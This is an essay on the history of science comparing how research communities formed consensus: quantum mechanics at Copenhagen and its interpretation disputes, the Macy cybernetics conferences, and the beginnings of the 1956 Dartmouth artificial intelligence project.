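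In the early 1920s Alfred Landé, a German theorist, found a formula that fitted the data. He multiplied the normal energy shift of each level by a factor g, calculated from the level's quantum numbers. For the sodium line that splits into four, g is 2/3 in the upper level and 2 in the lower. The upper level splits into two, shifted by +1/3 and −1/3, and the lower into two, shifted by +1 and −1. Each of the four possible jumps between them displaces the line by the difference between the two shifts, giving lines at +2/3, −2/3, +4/3 and −4/3.

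The formula had no physical basis. Landé and Werner Heisenberg, then a student of Sommerfeld's, could make it work only by giving the core of the atom half-integer quantum numbers, which the recipe did not allow. Wolfgang Pauli, another of Sommerfeld's students, calculated values of g in the same way. Heisenberg found the calculation "extraordinarily beautiful", but Pauli thought it abominable. The missing physical basis was electron spin, a built-in angular momentum that makes each electron a small magnet. George Uhlenbeck and Samuel Goudsmit proposed spin in Leiden in 1925, and *One hundred years ago Alfred Landé unriddled the Anomalous Zeeman Effect* (2022) credits Landé with foreshadowing it.

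By 1923 there were so many difficulties of this kind that Max Born, in Göttingen, declared that the concepts of physics "must be reconstructed from the ground up" (quoted in Ball, *The Tumultuous Birth of Quantum Mechanics*). Atomic physicists were still better off than the early electricians, because they had similar training, trusted one another's measurements, and knew that any good theory would have to reproduce the observed spectra. Spectra were a shared test object, since hydrogen gives the same lines in every laboratory. Copenhagen is therefore better evidence about how a science replaces a broken paradigm than about how it acquires its first one.

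### Fellowships in a neutral country

Copenhagen had almost no history as a centre of physics. *Something rotten in the state of Denmark* (Physics Today, 2023) reviews a book by the historian Alexei Kojevnikov, who attributes the city's rise mainly to the politics of the time. After the First World War the victors boycotted scientists from Germany, which had been the leading country in the natural sciences. Denmark had stayed neutral and kept its German ties, so physicists from both sides could meet there.

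Denmark's neutrality also helped Bohr raise money. In 1919 the Danish government created the Rask-Ørsted Foundation with proceeds from selling the Danish West Indies to the United States. Knudsen, in *Pursuing common cultural ideals*, describes the foundation as part of a policy to bridge the divide between the war's winners and losers. Bohr used its money to invite his first foreign visitors, who came mostly from small countries in northern and central Europe, according to Kojevnikov (2013), in *The Copenhagen community*. The Carlsberg Foundation, endowed by a brewer, also contributed. Then the International Education Board, a Rockefeller charity, paid to enlarge the institute and gave fellowships to young researchers, including Heisenberg, Goudsmit and Pascual Jordan. Aaserud, in *Niels Bohr as fund raiser*, explains that the board looked for general quality and prestige and did not ask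 for specific research goals. Visitors could therefore work on whatever they thought most urgent.

Robertson's *Birthplace of a New Physics* counts more than sixty physicists from 17 countries who worked at the institute in its first decade. Most were young, and many had poor job prospects at home. German academic careers traditionally began with the post of Privatdozent, a lecturer without a regular salary, and hyperinflation had made that hard to live on. A fellowship in Copenhagen was a temporary substitute. It usually lasted one or two years and offered no prospect of promotion in Denmark, so the visitors moved on and took what they had learned with them.

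Bohr needed someone to talk to while he worked out his ideas, so he made some visitors his "helpers". Former visitors later wrote warmly of a "Copenhagen spirit" of free and informal discussion. Aaserud thinks they remembered it this way because they stayed only a short time and saw little of the administration and fundraising that took up much of Bohr's effort. Their accounts also played down disagreements. Physics Today notes that Heisenberg strongly opposed Bohr's early theories, though both men claimed otherwise after the Second World War.

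Bohr's institute was one of several centres that young physicists moved between. Heisenberg took his doctorate with Sommerfeld in Munich, became Born's assistant in Göttingen and spent the winter of 1924–25 in Copenhagen. Physics Today's *Postdocs then and now* (2021) describes how physicists also shared drafts and wrote to one another constantly, so an idea could reach another city before a journal printed it.

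Kojevnikov, in *Knabenphysik* (German for "boys' physics"), estimates that the new discipline consisted of about 200 postdoctoral and graduate students. Within 18 months of Heisenberg's first paper on quantum mechanics in 1925, more than 200 publications had taken up its ideas, and most of their authors were under 30 and had no permanent post. These figures appear in a lecture abstract from the chemistry department at the University of British Columbia, Kojevnikov's university.

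### How much of the breakthrough came from Copenhagen

Heisenberg's winter with Bohr looked like a failure at the time, and Ball describes months of frustration and little success. Heisenberg made his breakthrough the following summer, after returning to Göttingen, while on holiday on the North Sea island of Helgoland. He did not write to Bohr about the resulting paper until the end of August, when it was about to appear in print.

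Heisenberg's main idea nevertheless owed a great deal to Copenhagen. In *How Can It Be Like That?*, Bub traces it to Hendrik Kramers, Bohr's Dutch assistant, who had developed a theory of how atoms disperse light. Physicists could observe the light from an electron's jump between two of Bohr's orbits, but not the orbits themselves. Heisenberg therefore replaced the position of an electron in one orbit with a table of numbers, one for each possible jump, and did the same for its momentum.

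Heisenberg then had to decide how to multiply two such tables. An atom can go from level m to level n by way of a third level k, and the frequencies of the two steps add up to that of the direct jump. To get the m-to-n entry of the product, he multiplied the m-to-k entry of the first table by the k-to-n entry of the second, and added up the results for every k. Under this rule, the order of multiplication matters. Born recognised the rule as matrix multiplication, and he, Jordan and Heisenberg completed the theory later in 1925. For position X and momentum P, the theory gives XP − PX = ih/2π, where i is the square root of −1. In ordinary mechanics the difference would be zero.

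Erwin Schrödinger reached an equivalent theory by a different route. Louis de Broglie had suggested in Paris in 1924 that particles of matter behave in some ways like waves. Schrödinger, a professor in Zurich who had no part in the work on matrices, found an equation for such waves and published it in 1926. Most physicists found it easier to use than matrices. His success is strong evidence that physicists could have reached the new theory without Bohr's institute, though perhaps later.

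Historians now credit the quantum revolution to many people. Joas (2025), in *The Role of Applications in the History of Quantum Mechanics*, calls it a collaborative effort of several dozen people, working mainly in Göttingen, Copenhagen and Munich. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *The Networks of Early Quantum Theory* compares these three centres with Berlin, where Albert Einstein at first ran a physics institute from his flat. It suggests that Berlin may have done less well because its researchers were more conservative and self-sufficient, whereas the other three centres depended on exchange with one another. By Geddes's argument, we need to study less successful cases such as Berlin, but one such case cannot isolate the cause. Schrödinger's independence in Zurich is also evidence against treating exchange as necessary for success.

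Copenhagen contributed more after 1925. During a visit in late 1926, Paul Dirac, who had developed his own version of the theory in Cambridge, worked out a general scheme covering both matrices and waves. Jordan did the same independently in Göttingen. Early in 1927 Heisenberg, by then on Bohr's staff, derived the uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely position and momentum can both be known. Bohr spent much of that year on complementarity, his account of why experimenters need both the wave and particle pictures but can never apply them at once. The institute probably did more to shape the interpretation of quantum mechanics than to produce its equations.

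### Agreement on the mathematics

In 1926 physicists had two theories of quantum mechanics that looked nothing alike. Schrödinger showed that they gave the same results for the experiments of the day, and the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1927 that they were two forms of one theory. Many textbooks credit Schrödinger with the whole proof, but Bub considers this a mistake.

Born had meanwhile connected the mathematics to what a detector registers. Schrödinger's equation describes a wave function, ψ, which has a value at every point in space. In the summer of 1926, Born proposed that the square of its size at a point gives the probability of finding the particle there. If ψ is twice as large at one place as at another, the particle is four times as likely to be found at the first. Born needed the rule to work out how particles scatter in collisions.

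Physicists then applied the theory to almost everything they could. In October 1927 Born and Heisenberg told the Solvay conference, a meeting of leading physicists in Brussels, that quantum mechanics was a "closed theory" whose basic assumptions would need no further change. Joas points out that many of their colleagues expected another upheaval soon and hoped that applications would bring it on, but it did not come. The same mathematics now underlies computer chips and medical scanners, and no experiment has contradicted the theory, though it still does not describe gravity. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality* reports that three-quarters of respondents to a survey the journal Nature ran for the theory's centenary expected a more complete theory to replace it.

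The Copenhagen network developed shared methods and a theory that has since passed tests its founders did not foresee. Its members agreed in about two years, and agreeing that quickly was safe because anyone who doubted the mathematics could calculate a spectrum and compare it with a measurement.

### Agreement on the interpretation

No such check was available for the meaning of the wave function. Under Schrödinger's equation, a particle's wave function spreads out smoothly, yet a detector finds the particle in one place. Bohr and Heisenberg developed the view that a particle has no definite position until someone measures it, and that the wave function describes the particle completely. Einstein objected that the theory must be incomplete. But in 1932 von Neumann published a proof that seemed to rule out adding "hidden variables", such as definite positions, and most physicists accepted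 it. The historian Max Jammer later called the resulting consensus an "almost unchallenged monocracy of the Copenhagen school".

David Bohm, an American physicist at Princeton, wrote the first full alternative in 1951 and published it in 1952. Oldofredi (2023), in *Orthodox or Dissident?*, sets out the derivation. Bohm wrote the wave function as ψ = Re^(iS/ħ), where R is the size of the wave, S determines its phase, and ħ is h/2π. Schrödinger's equation then splits into two:

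- The first looks like a classical equation of motion for a particle of mass m, with one extra term, −(ħ²/2m)(∇²R)/R. Bohm called this the quantum potential. It acts on the particle in addition to any ordinary force.
- The second looks like the equation for a fluid that is neither created nor destroyed, with density R² and velocity ∇S/m, the rate at which S changes from place to place divided by the mass.

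Bohm took ∇S/m to be the velocity of an actual particle, which the wave guides. If the positions of many particles are initially distributed according to R², the second equation implies that they continue to follow R². Since R² is also Born's probability, Bohm's theory predicts the same results as the standard one. The particle always has a position, and the outcome looks random only because nobody can know exactly where it started.

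Pauli dismissed Bohm's theory before reading it carefully. He called it "simple minded", and later "almost plagiarism" because de Broglie had presented a similar idea at the 1927 Solvay conference and dropped it after criticism from Pauli and others. Bohm replied that any paper short enough for Pauli to read would be too short to answer his objections. Pauli eventually read the manuscript and responded less negatively, but he was still complaining of plagiarism in January 1952. Oldofredi concludes from letters like these that most of the opposition had no scientific basis.

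Some of Bohm's friends blamed politics for the poor reception of his theory. He had refused to answer a congressional committee's questions about communist activities, Princeton did not renew his appointment, and he moved to São Paulo, where American officials took away his passport. In *Science and exile*, Freire gives more weight to the habits of physicists. Bohm found collaborators in Brazil and kept working on the theory there, but university courses and textbooks left out rival interpretations, and Bohr's supporters managed to label the dispute as philosophy. Bohm's group also obtained no new results, which was a fair reason for physicists to work on something else. But Freire points out that the label made new results less likely, because it discouraged people from working on the problem.

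In 1957 Hugh Everett, a doctoral student at Princeton, proposed instead to keep Schrödinger's equation and drop the assumption that measurement selects one outcome. Suppose a particle's wave function covers two positions, and an observer measures where the particle is. If the equation also applies to the observer, the particle and observer end up in a combined state with two parts. In one part the observer has recorded the first position, and in the other the second. Everett held that both parts are equally real. Since the observer in each part remembers a single result, the world looks just as it would if only one outcome had occurred. Others later called this the many-worlds interpretation.

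Everett's supervisor, John Wheeler, had worked with Bohr and wanted his approval. *The Origin of the Everettian Heresy* (Osnaghi, Freitas and Freire, 2009) uses unpublished documents to reconstruct the debate that followed between Princeton and Copenhagen. Everett visited Copenhagen in 1959, after he had left academic physics for defence research, but neither side persuaded the other.

More than twelve years later Léon Rosenfeld, one of Bohr's closest collaborators, wrote in a letter quoted by Bub that neither he nor Bohr had had any patience with Everett, who was "undescribably" stupid and "could not understand the simplest things in quantum mechanics". Bohr had died in 1962, so the letter is better evidence of Rosenfeld's opinion than of Bohr's. *On the problem of the interpretation of quantum physics* (2014) records that Rosenfeld also argued to another physicist, John Bell, that a wave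 function for the whole universe would make our view of it "that of God". In Bohr's account someone outside a system describes it, which is impossible when the system is the whole universe.

Defenders of the orthodox view damaged at least one critic's career. In the 1960s Rosenfeld championed a theory of measurement by three Italian physicists, which he thought vindicated Bohr. Klaus Tausk, a young Brazilian at the International Centre for Theoretical Physics in Trieste, wrote a paper criticising the theory. Freire's later book on the dissidents, which Bub reviews, shows that Rosenfeld helped to prevent the paper's further publication. Tausk's supervisor abandoned him, and he barely obtained his doctorate. Bub is not neutral, since he was a student in Bohm's group and used Tausk's paper in his own work. If the account is right, it is a clear example of lock-in, because a young critic who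 saw what happened to Tausk would have had good reason to keep quiet.

### Was it reasonable to leave the question alone?

Historians have questioned whether there was a single Copenhagen doctrine to enforce. Heisenberg coined the name only in 1955, while defending the orthodox view against critics. He and Bohr disagreed about several things, including the role of measurement. On one reading, Bohr did not believe that the wave function physically collapses during a measurement, while Heisenberg, Born and Dirac gave such jumps a central place. Oldofredi accepts these differences but finds a common core. The founders all thought that chance was fundamental and the theory complete, and they disliked any attempt to bring back pictures of particles moving along paths, so they agreed enough to exclude Bohm.

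Physicists of the 1950s also had no experiment that could distinguish between the rival interpretations of quantum mechanics. Eighteenth-century electricians similarly could not tell whether electricity was one fluid or two, and they sensibly carried on with work that did not depend on the answer. Renato Renner, who studies quantum foundations in Zurich, defended his colleagues who simply calculate, telling Nature, "We wouldn't have a quantum computer if everyone was like me."

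Both points are good reasons for most physicists to work on other things, but poor reasons to teach students that only one interpretation is possible, when Bohm had produced another that gave the same predictions. They also don't explain why this interpretation became the orthodox one. Nikolić (2008), in *Would Bohr be born if Bohm were born before Born?*, imagines a history in which someone rewrites Schrödinger's equation in Bohm's form straight away. Physicists used to deterministic laws accept the result, and Bohr's view looks too radical to take seriously. This history is plausible but, like Fleck's alternative history of syphilis, can't be tested. It also fits the real history imperfectly, because de Broglie did propose particle paths in 1927 and failed to win acceptance for them. Nikolić answers that de Broglie had no theory of measurement and so could not reproduce all the standard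 predictions.

### Bell's theorem

In Bohm's theory, when two particles share a wave function, the motion of each can depend on where the other is at that instant, however far apart they are. Bell, an Irish physicist, took Bohm's work seriously and asked whether this oddity was a defect of Bohm's theory or a consequence of quantum mechanics itself. He published his answer in 1964, but it is easiest to follow in a version that John Clauser and three colleagues worked out in 1969.

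Two particles fly apart to two distant laboratories. The first laboratory can make either of two measurements, A or A′, and the second can make B or B′. Each gives +1 or −1. Suppose that the particles carry the answers to all four measurements with them, and that the choice made in one laboratory has no effect on the result in the other. For any pair of particles, consider the quantity

AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′).

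If B and B′ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is +2 or −2. If they differ, the first bracket is 0 and the second is +2 or −2. The total is therefore always +2 or −2, so its average over many pairs must lie between those values. Quantum mechanics predicts that, for suitable particles and directions of measurement, the average has an absolute value of 2√2, or about 2.83.

Clauser in the 1970s and Alain Aspect in the 1980s did the experiments, and the results agreed with quantum mechanics. No theory in which particles carry fixed answers and distant choices have no influence can match them. The results did not decide between the interpretations. Bohm's theory is consistent with them because it allows the distant influence, and Everett's and Bohr's are consistent because they reject the assumption that each measurement has a single answer fixed in advance. But the experiments showed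 that physicists could test ideas arising from a question they had dismissed as philosophy. Clauser, Aspect and the Austrian physicist Anton Zeilinger shared a Nobel Prize for such work in 2022. Research on entanglement, the shared states of distant particles, also contributed to quantum cryptography and quantum computing.

Freire calls Bell's theorem a by-product of Bohm's interpretation. Einstein and two colleagues drew attention to entangled states in 1935, but according to Bub, physicists largely ignored these states until Bell. Bell's argument needs little more than school arithmetic once someone has thought of the right question, so a physicist could have found it in the 1930s. The experiments might still have had to wait for better light sources and detectors. The orthodox view may therefore have delayed thought on the subject by up to three decades, and experiments probably by less.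 In formal models of premature agreement, such delays are a general risk, and this is a rare well-documented example.

### Surveys of physicists

If evidence had settled the interpretation of quantum mechanics, most physicists should agree on it by now. In *Has Anything Changed?*, Jedlička, Kos and colleagues (2025) polled researchers at the four largest research institutions in the Czech Republic and compared the answers with four earlier polls. They recruited respondents by email and used ten of the sixteen questions from a 2011 poll of 33 conference participants. After excluding people from unrelated fields and anyone who finished in under eight minutes, they had 40 valid questionnaires. Thirty of those respondents answered the question about interpretation, and a majority of them chose the Copenhagen interpretation.

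It had also come first in 2011. The table gives the shares in two other earlier polls and in Nature's much larger 2025 survey.

| Poll | Respondents | Copenhagen | Many worlds | Bohm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop in Maryland, 1997 | 48 | 27% | 17% | 8% |
| Physicists at eight universities, 2016 | 149 | 39% | 6% | 2% |
| Nature, 2025 | over 1,100 | 36% | 15% | 7% |

The exception was a 2013 conference in Germany, where 63 per cent of 76 participants favoured Bohm's theory and 4 per cent Copenhagen. Its organisers had mostly invited people who shared their views. Jedlička and colleagues think that differences in who was polled explain most of the apparent swings, and that preferences have been "rather stable" for 25 years. Their own poll adds little support because it had only 30 answers. At that size, a share of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 18 points either way, so the poll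 could have missed a large shift. But the five polls together suggest that Copenhagen has stayed the most popular choice among physicists who do not specialise in the question. Many of them have no preference, and 36 per cent chose no interpretation in 2016.

Training may be part of the reason. In the Czech poll, people who agreed with Bohr that the wave function is a complete description had seldom changed their interpretation, and the researchers suggest this is because students learn the Copenhagen interpretation by default. Scientific American reports that almost half the experimenters in Nature's survey favoured it, compared with only 20 per cent of respondents who had done research on quantum foundations or philosophy. Closer study may have put them off it, or people who already disliked it may have been more likely to take up such research.

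Only 24 per cent of Nature's respondents thought their preferred interpretation was correct, and the rest regarded it as adequate or merely useful. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) broke the same survey down by career stage and found a similar diversity of views in every generation, so the dissenters are not dying out as Franklin's opponents did.

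## The Macy conferences on cybernetics, 1946–1953

After the Second World War, scientists met in New York to discuss feedback, brains and computers. The Josiah Macy, Jr. Foundation supported their ten conferences over seven years. The participants were exceptional, and included the mathematicians John von Neumann and Norbert Wiener and the anthropologists Margaret Mead and Gregory Bateson. But they had nothing comparable to the spectra that the physicists who passed through Copenhagen could use to check a new theory, which looked the same in every laboratory. The conferences made cybernetics famous, but it never became a science with agreed problems and methods.

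### Feedback and the search for a common language

The group first came together around the idea of negative feedback, in which a system uses the error in its last action to correct the next one. During the war, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on machines to aim anti-aircraft guns. They noticed that a tracking system that corrects too strongly swings further and further off target. Suppose a gun points 10 metres to one side of an aircraft, and each correction moves the aim back by k times the current error. The new error is (1 − k) times the old one. If k is 0.5, the errors run 10, 5, 2.5 and so on towards zero. If k is 2.5, they run 10, −15, 22.5, and the gun overshoots by more each time.

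Wiener and Bigelow asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients moved like this. He told them about people with damage to the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings in ever wider arcs. According to Lamm's *Theoreticians as Professional Outsiders*, the three men later suggested in a 1943 paper that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

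Rosenblueth had already presented these ideas in May 1942, at a small meeting on hypnosis and conditioned reflexes organised by the Macy Foundation, a medical charity. His talk excited people more than the official topics did. According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *The Coalescence of Cybernetics*, Mead later claimed that she was too absorbed to notice she had broken a tooth. Bateson and Warren McCulloch, a psychiatrist who studied the nervous system, pressed for more meetings. Frank Fremont-Smith, who ran the foundation's medical office, arranged the series and made McCulloch its chairman.

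The core group had about twenty members, mostly from mathematics, neurophysiology, psychology, psychiatry and anthropology. More than forty guests attended, most of them only once. The group met twice a year until 1948 and then annually. Each conference lasted two days, except the last, which lasted three. The meetings totaled about 21 days over seven years, roughly the length of a single phage course. The participants were established researchers who came by invitation and spent most of their time in discussion. Nobody trained students or ran experiments at the meetings.

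The conferences' stated aim was a common language for the sciences, and Fremont-Smith opened each one by reminding the members of it. Heinz von Foerster, an electrical engineer from Austria, edited the proceedings from 1949. *Awakening Cybernetics* (Pangaro and Temizel, 2022) quotes his explanation that the members shared "an experiment with a set of conceptual models" that seemed useful in every field. They did not share a body of material or "a single problem", so by his description they had no shared test object.

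### Is the brain analog or digital?

An analog machine represents a number by the size of something continuous, such as a voltage, while a digital machine uses components that can each rest only in certain distinct states. An analog machine might store 372 as 3.72 volts. If the voltage drifts up by one per cent, the machine reads 376. Its accuracy depends on how precisely it was built. A digital machine stores the 3, the 7 and the 2 separately. Small drifts do no harm because each component settles back into its proper state, but a component that fails can turn 372 into 972. For more precision, the builder adds another component, which costs the same as the last.

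McCulloch and Walter Pitts, a young logician, had argued in 1943 that a nerve cell works like a switch because it either fires or does not. A cell that fires only when two others fire together computes "and", while a cell that fires when either does computes "or". Networks of such cells can carry out any operation in elementary logic. In *Why the Mind Is in the Head*, McCulloch concluded that the nervous system is "par excellence a logical machine". But a cell's firing rate and the chemistry around it vary continuously, so a physiologist could just as reasonably regard the brain as analog.

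The argument began at the first conference, in March 1946. Von Neumann described digital computers, McCulloch described his networks, and the neurophysiologist Ralph Gerard objected that the brain's operations were much more analog than digital. The American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary* describes how the dispute continued. It draws mainly on two later histories because no proceedings of the first five meetings exist.

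The psychologist Heinrich Klüver pointed out that nobody could explain how a brain perceives form, as when a listener recognises a tune in a new key. Wolfgang Köhler, a leader of Gestalt psychology, thought that perception depended on continuous electrical fields across the surface of the brain. At the second conference the group tried to define "field" and "Gestalt", but its members disagreed about both, so they postponed the matter until Köhler could come. He spoke a year later, in October 1947. Pitts and McCulloch told him that his theory had no empirical basis, and a long argument followed about continuous fields and discrete signals.

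In 1949 the group settled one point. Von Neumann, who was absent, sent a message saying that by his calculation the brain had too few neurons to account for what people can do, so something else, such as the biochemistry inside each cell, must contribute. This pleased the physiologists, but Pitts then showed that the calculation was invalid, which removed an argument for the analog side without supporting the digital one.

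Gerard opened the seventh conference, in March 1950, with the paper *Some of the Problems Concerning Digital Notions in the Central Nervous System*. He made essentially the same points as he had four years earlier, and the debate frustrated many of the participants. Bateson asked the group to clarify the distinction between analog and digital. Klüver complained that Köhler's fields and McCulloch's networks were both too abstract to explain how anyone sees.

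A neuron can send all-or-none impulses at a continuously varying rate, so whether it is digital depends on which of the two carries the information. The participants had no way to measure which one did, so talking longer could not have settled the question. The best argument on the digital side was a proof about idealised neurons. McCulloch himself acknowledged in 1948, as Lamm reports, that it showed what such networks could compute but not how a nervous system achieved any particular result. When Lwoff watched single bacteria divide in Paris, the sceptics about lysogeny could see what the result meant for their view, whereas Gerard, Köhler and Pitts had never agreed on a result that would change any of their minds.

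On 29 November 1946, soon after the second conference, von Neumann wrote to Wiener that studying the brain with the methods of neurology was like studying an early computer with "no methods of intervention more delicate than playing with a fire hose". He proposed that they try to understand viruses and bacteriophages completely instead. The Macy group kept the brain as its subject, whereas Delbrück's group had agreed two years earlier to concentrate on seven bacteriophages.

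### Newcomers and departures

Von Neumann persuaded the organisers to invite a geneticist and chose Delbrück, whom they expected to join the core group. Delbrück came to the fifth conference, in the spring of 1948. Mead and Bateson had devoted the first day to language. The second day's talks dealt with order and chaos, a mathematical model of the pecking order among chickens, and the concept of "I". Delbrück never went back, and in the 1960s he told the historian Steve Heims that the meeting had been "vacuous in the extreme and positively inane". This is only one man's view, and his opinion may have grown harsher over time. Von Neumann's favoured subject may also have received little attention that weekend.

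Other guests fared little better. Erik Erikson, who spoke on child psychiatry in 1947, was uneasy with the group's interest in machines, and some members thought he was not rigorous enough. Bateson wanted him in the core group, but others blocked it. The British psychiatrist Ross Ashby came once, in 1952, to present his homeostat, an electrical device that responded to a disturbance by switching at random among about 390,000 arrangements until it reached a stable one. Bigelow and Pitts pressed him on whether this counted as learning, and Bigelow saw no advantage in searching at random rather than systematically. Ashby later became one of the best-known cyberneticians.

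Whitaker (2003) suggests in *The Macy Conferences* that the invitations helped keep the group divided, because members tended to invite acquaintances who shared their outlook. But some newcomers settled in. The group received von Foerster's 1949 talk on memory politely, made him editor, and adopted his proposal to put "cybernetics", the title of Wiener's recent book, in the name of the conferences. By then, six of the ten conferences had taken place.

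Several founding members left. The psychologist Molly Harrower, upset by Köhler's reception, resigned before the sixth conference. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld dropped out, and neither Wiener nor von Neumann attended after 1950. McCulloch told the ninth conference that secrecy now prevented von Neumann and others from discussing some of their work. The organisers moved the tenth conference to Princeton, supposedly for von Neumann's convenience, although he had already left the group. Hans-Lukas Teuber, one of the editors, thought the discussion there so empty that he threatened to resign if it was published, and the foundation printed only the papers.

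Von Neumann followed his own advice about studying reproduction, but he approached it mathematically. In 1948 he lectured on *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, and he soon worked out how a machine could copy itself. The machine needs a builder that can make anything from a description, a copier that duplicates descriptions, and a controller. The controller has the copier make two copies of a description. The builder uses up one in making the object, and the controller attaches the other to the object. If the description covers the builder, copier and controller together, the new machine can also reproduce. Living cells similarly copy their DNA as it stands and also use it as instructions. This was probably the deepest theory that any member of the group produced in those years, and it did not depend on agreement within the group.

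### What the group agreed on

McCulloch's 1953 *Summary of the Points of Agreement Reached in the Previous Nine Conferences* begins with an apology. He wrote that the data came from "extremely dissimilar methods" and that the consensus had never been unanimous. He added that the most notable agreement was that members knew one another better and had learned "to fight fair in our shirt sleeves".

The rest of the summary lists more substantial agreements. The members had agreed on definitions of feedback and of analog and digital machines, and had realised that what matters in a feedback loop is the information it carries about the result of the last action, not the energy. But on the brain, McCulloch reported that the group considered discrete signals the only way nerve cells could normally handle so much information. He had argued for this view himself, and two of his opponents, Gerard and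 Klüver, had rejected it in 1950. He admitted that readers might find the consensus more often in his statement than in the published discussions.

One of his examples shows how the format left even an answerable question unanswered. McCulloch had worked out that six neurons, linked in three feedback loops, were enough to make an animal prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No single scale of value can describe such preferences. The group discussed a similar question about how often one chicken dominates a second, the second a third, and the third the first. Someone could have answered it by observing chickens and counting, but the group had no adequate data and dropped the question. Members did try out ideas in their own laboratories, but they found the six months between meetings too short to collect enough evidence.

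The members also had trouble with their common language. At one point they grew so tired of far-fetched uses of "feedback" that they agreed to try to avoid the subject for the rest of the conference. McCulloch ended his summary by hoping that they would also agree to use "quantity of information" very sparingly.

### What spread from the meetings

The conferences failed by the standards of the phage group. Whitaker observes that the mathematicians and psychologists who attended were still mathematicians and psychologists when they left, and none claimed to have become a cybernetician. He also argues that the central ideas were in place by 1942 and that the ten conferences amplified them but added little except the name and some information theory. That is a fair correction to the usual story that cybernetics was born at the conferences, though most of the early discussions are lost, so it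 is hard to be sure what they added.

Amplifying an idea can still change other fields, but the meetings deserve more credit in some fields than in others. They deserve least in control engineering, because engineers had been analysing feedback for about two decades and no guest spoke about their work. Information theory also developed elsewhere. Claude Shannon, of Bell Laboratories, published his theory in 1948 and first attended in 1950, when he explained how to measure the redundancy of printed English. Ideas passed mainly from Shannon to the social scientists. Alex Bavelas, for example, arrived in 1948 as a follower of the Gestalt school, and by 1951 was describing his experiments on small groups in terms closer to information theory.

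The conferences contributed more to cognitive science, which treats thinking as information processing, though again they did not supply its first ideas. McCulloch and Pitts had published their model three years before the first meeting, and von Neumann drew on it in 1945 when he described the design of a stored-program computer. The conferences exposed psychologists to the model, and to the objections to it, year after year.

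Family therapy is the field that can be traced most clearly to the conferences. Bateson learned about feedback at the 1942 meeting, and ten years later he told the ninth conference that paradox was central to human communication. In 1956 he and his colleagues in California proposed that contradictory messages within a family could help cause schizophrenia. Later research gave that theory little support, but therapists continued to treat a family as a system whose members respond to one another.

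*A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) divides what followed the conferences into four traditions. It includes Alan Turing among the founders, though he never attended a Macy conference.

| Founders | What their work became | Where researchers continue it |
|---|---|---|
| Turing and von Neumann | Computer science, artificial intelligence and robotics | Computing and AI societies |
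| Wiener | Control engineering | Electrical engineering |
| McCulloch | "Second-order" cybernetics, which includes the observer in the system under study | American Society for Cybernetics |
| Bateson and Mead | Work on social systems and family therapy | American Society for Cybernetics and a group within sociology |

The first two groups did well, mostly under other names. The groups that kept the word "cybernetics" had more trouble. Von Foerster founded the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois in 1958, and it became the leading American centre. The laboratory lost its military funding in the 1970s, when Congress cut off such money for research without a military purpose, and von Foerster retired in 1976. Other universities set up cybernetics programmes, but these seldom outlived their founders' careers. The American Society for Cybernetics, founded in 1964, usually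 had fewer than 400 members. In 1987 it decided to focus almost entirely on second-order cybernetics, and its membership fell to about 100.

Mead told the society's first conference, in 1968, that she had expected real interdisciplinary research in a shared language, but "the whole thing fragmented". Umpleby, later the society's president, wonders whether it had ever been united, since its members never agreed on fundamentals. He also argues that, without lasting university programmes, researchers keep reinventing the ideas. His example is the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico, whose work on complex systems rarely refers to cybernetics.

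### Three histories with different questions

Heims, a physicist who became a historian, wrote mainly about the social scientists and left out most of the engineers and mathematicians. In the preface to *The Cybernetics Group* (1991), he admits that he did not find much of the social scientists' work convincing as science, and that he became more interested in how elite groups decide which research gets funded and published. His subject is therefore closest to the founding of a lasting discipline, but he has in mind the social sciences of postwar America, which the group could have influenced even if it failed to establish cybernetics.

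The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, in *The Mechanization of the Mind* (2000), was more concerned with theory. He treated cybernetics as the ancestor of artificial intelligence and cognitive science, and thought these fields had strayed from its ideas. By his count, which the American Society for Cybernetics reproduces, 17 of the conferences' roughly 54 discussions dealt with the logical machine as a model of both brain and computer, and no more than five dealt with robots. The categories are his own, but the count supports his view that the group's main subject was the mind. Gerard's objections show that the group had not earned agreement on its ideas about the mind by 1953.

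In *The Cybernetics Moment* (2015), the historian of technology Ronald Kline traced how the language of information spread into engineering, social science and journalism while cybernetics itself lost standing. This shared vocabulary comes nearest to shared methods, but people can use the same word without using the same method. Shannon measured information by how much a message reduces uncertainty, whatever the message means. At the eighth conference, in 1951, the British physicist Donald MacKay argued that a theory of information should take account of meaning, but the group could not agree on this.

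## The Dartmouth summer project and the neural-network researchers outside it

In the summer of 1956, three years after the last Macy conference, several people who had attended those meetings joined a project at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. John McCarthy, a young mathematician there, wanted to gather researchers who were trying to make machines think. He called the subject "artificial intelligence", partly to distinguish it from cybernetics and to avoid having to follow Norbert Wiener or argue with him. The name lasted, but the participants agreed on no method. Over the next decade or so, most American AI researchers settled on writing programs that manipulate symbols, and those who preferred neural networks had to continue their work largely outside the field.

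### Plans and attendance

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (1955), McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to support ten men for two months. They started from the conjecture that people could in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They expected "a significant advance" on at least one problem, such as using language or forming concepts, if a well-chosen group worked on it together for a summer. Their seven topics included "neuron nets", the approach that later lost out.

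According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, McCarthy requested $13,500, more than half of it for six salaries of $1,200. Robert Morison, who directed the foundation's biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks and called it "a modest gamble". In *The Dartmouth Conference*, McCarthy (1987) blamed the timing as well. He recalled that the money came through in December, when most people already had summer plans, and he did not think the project spent all of it.

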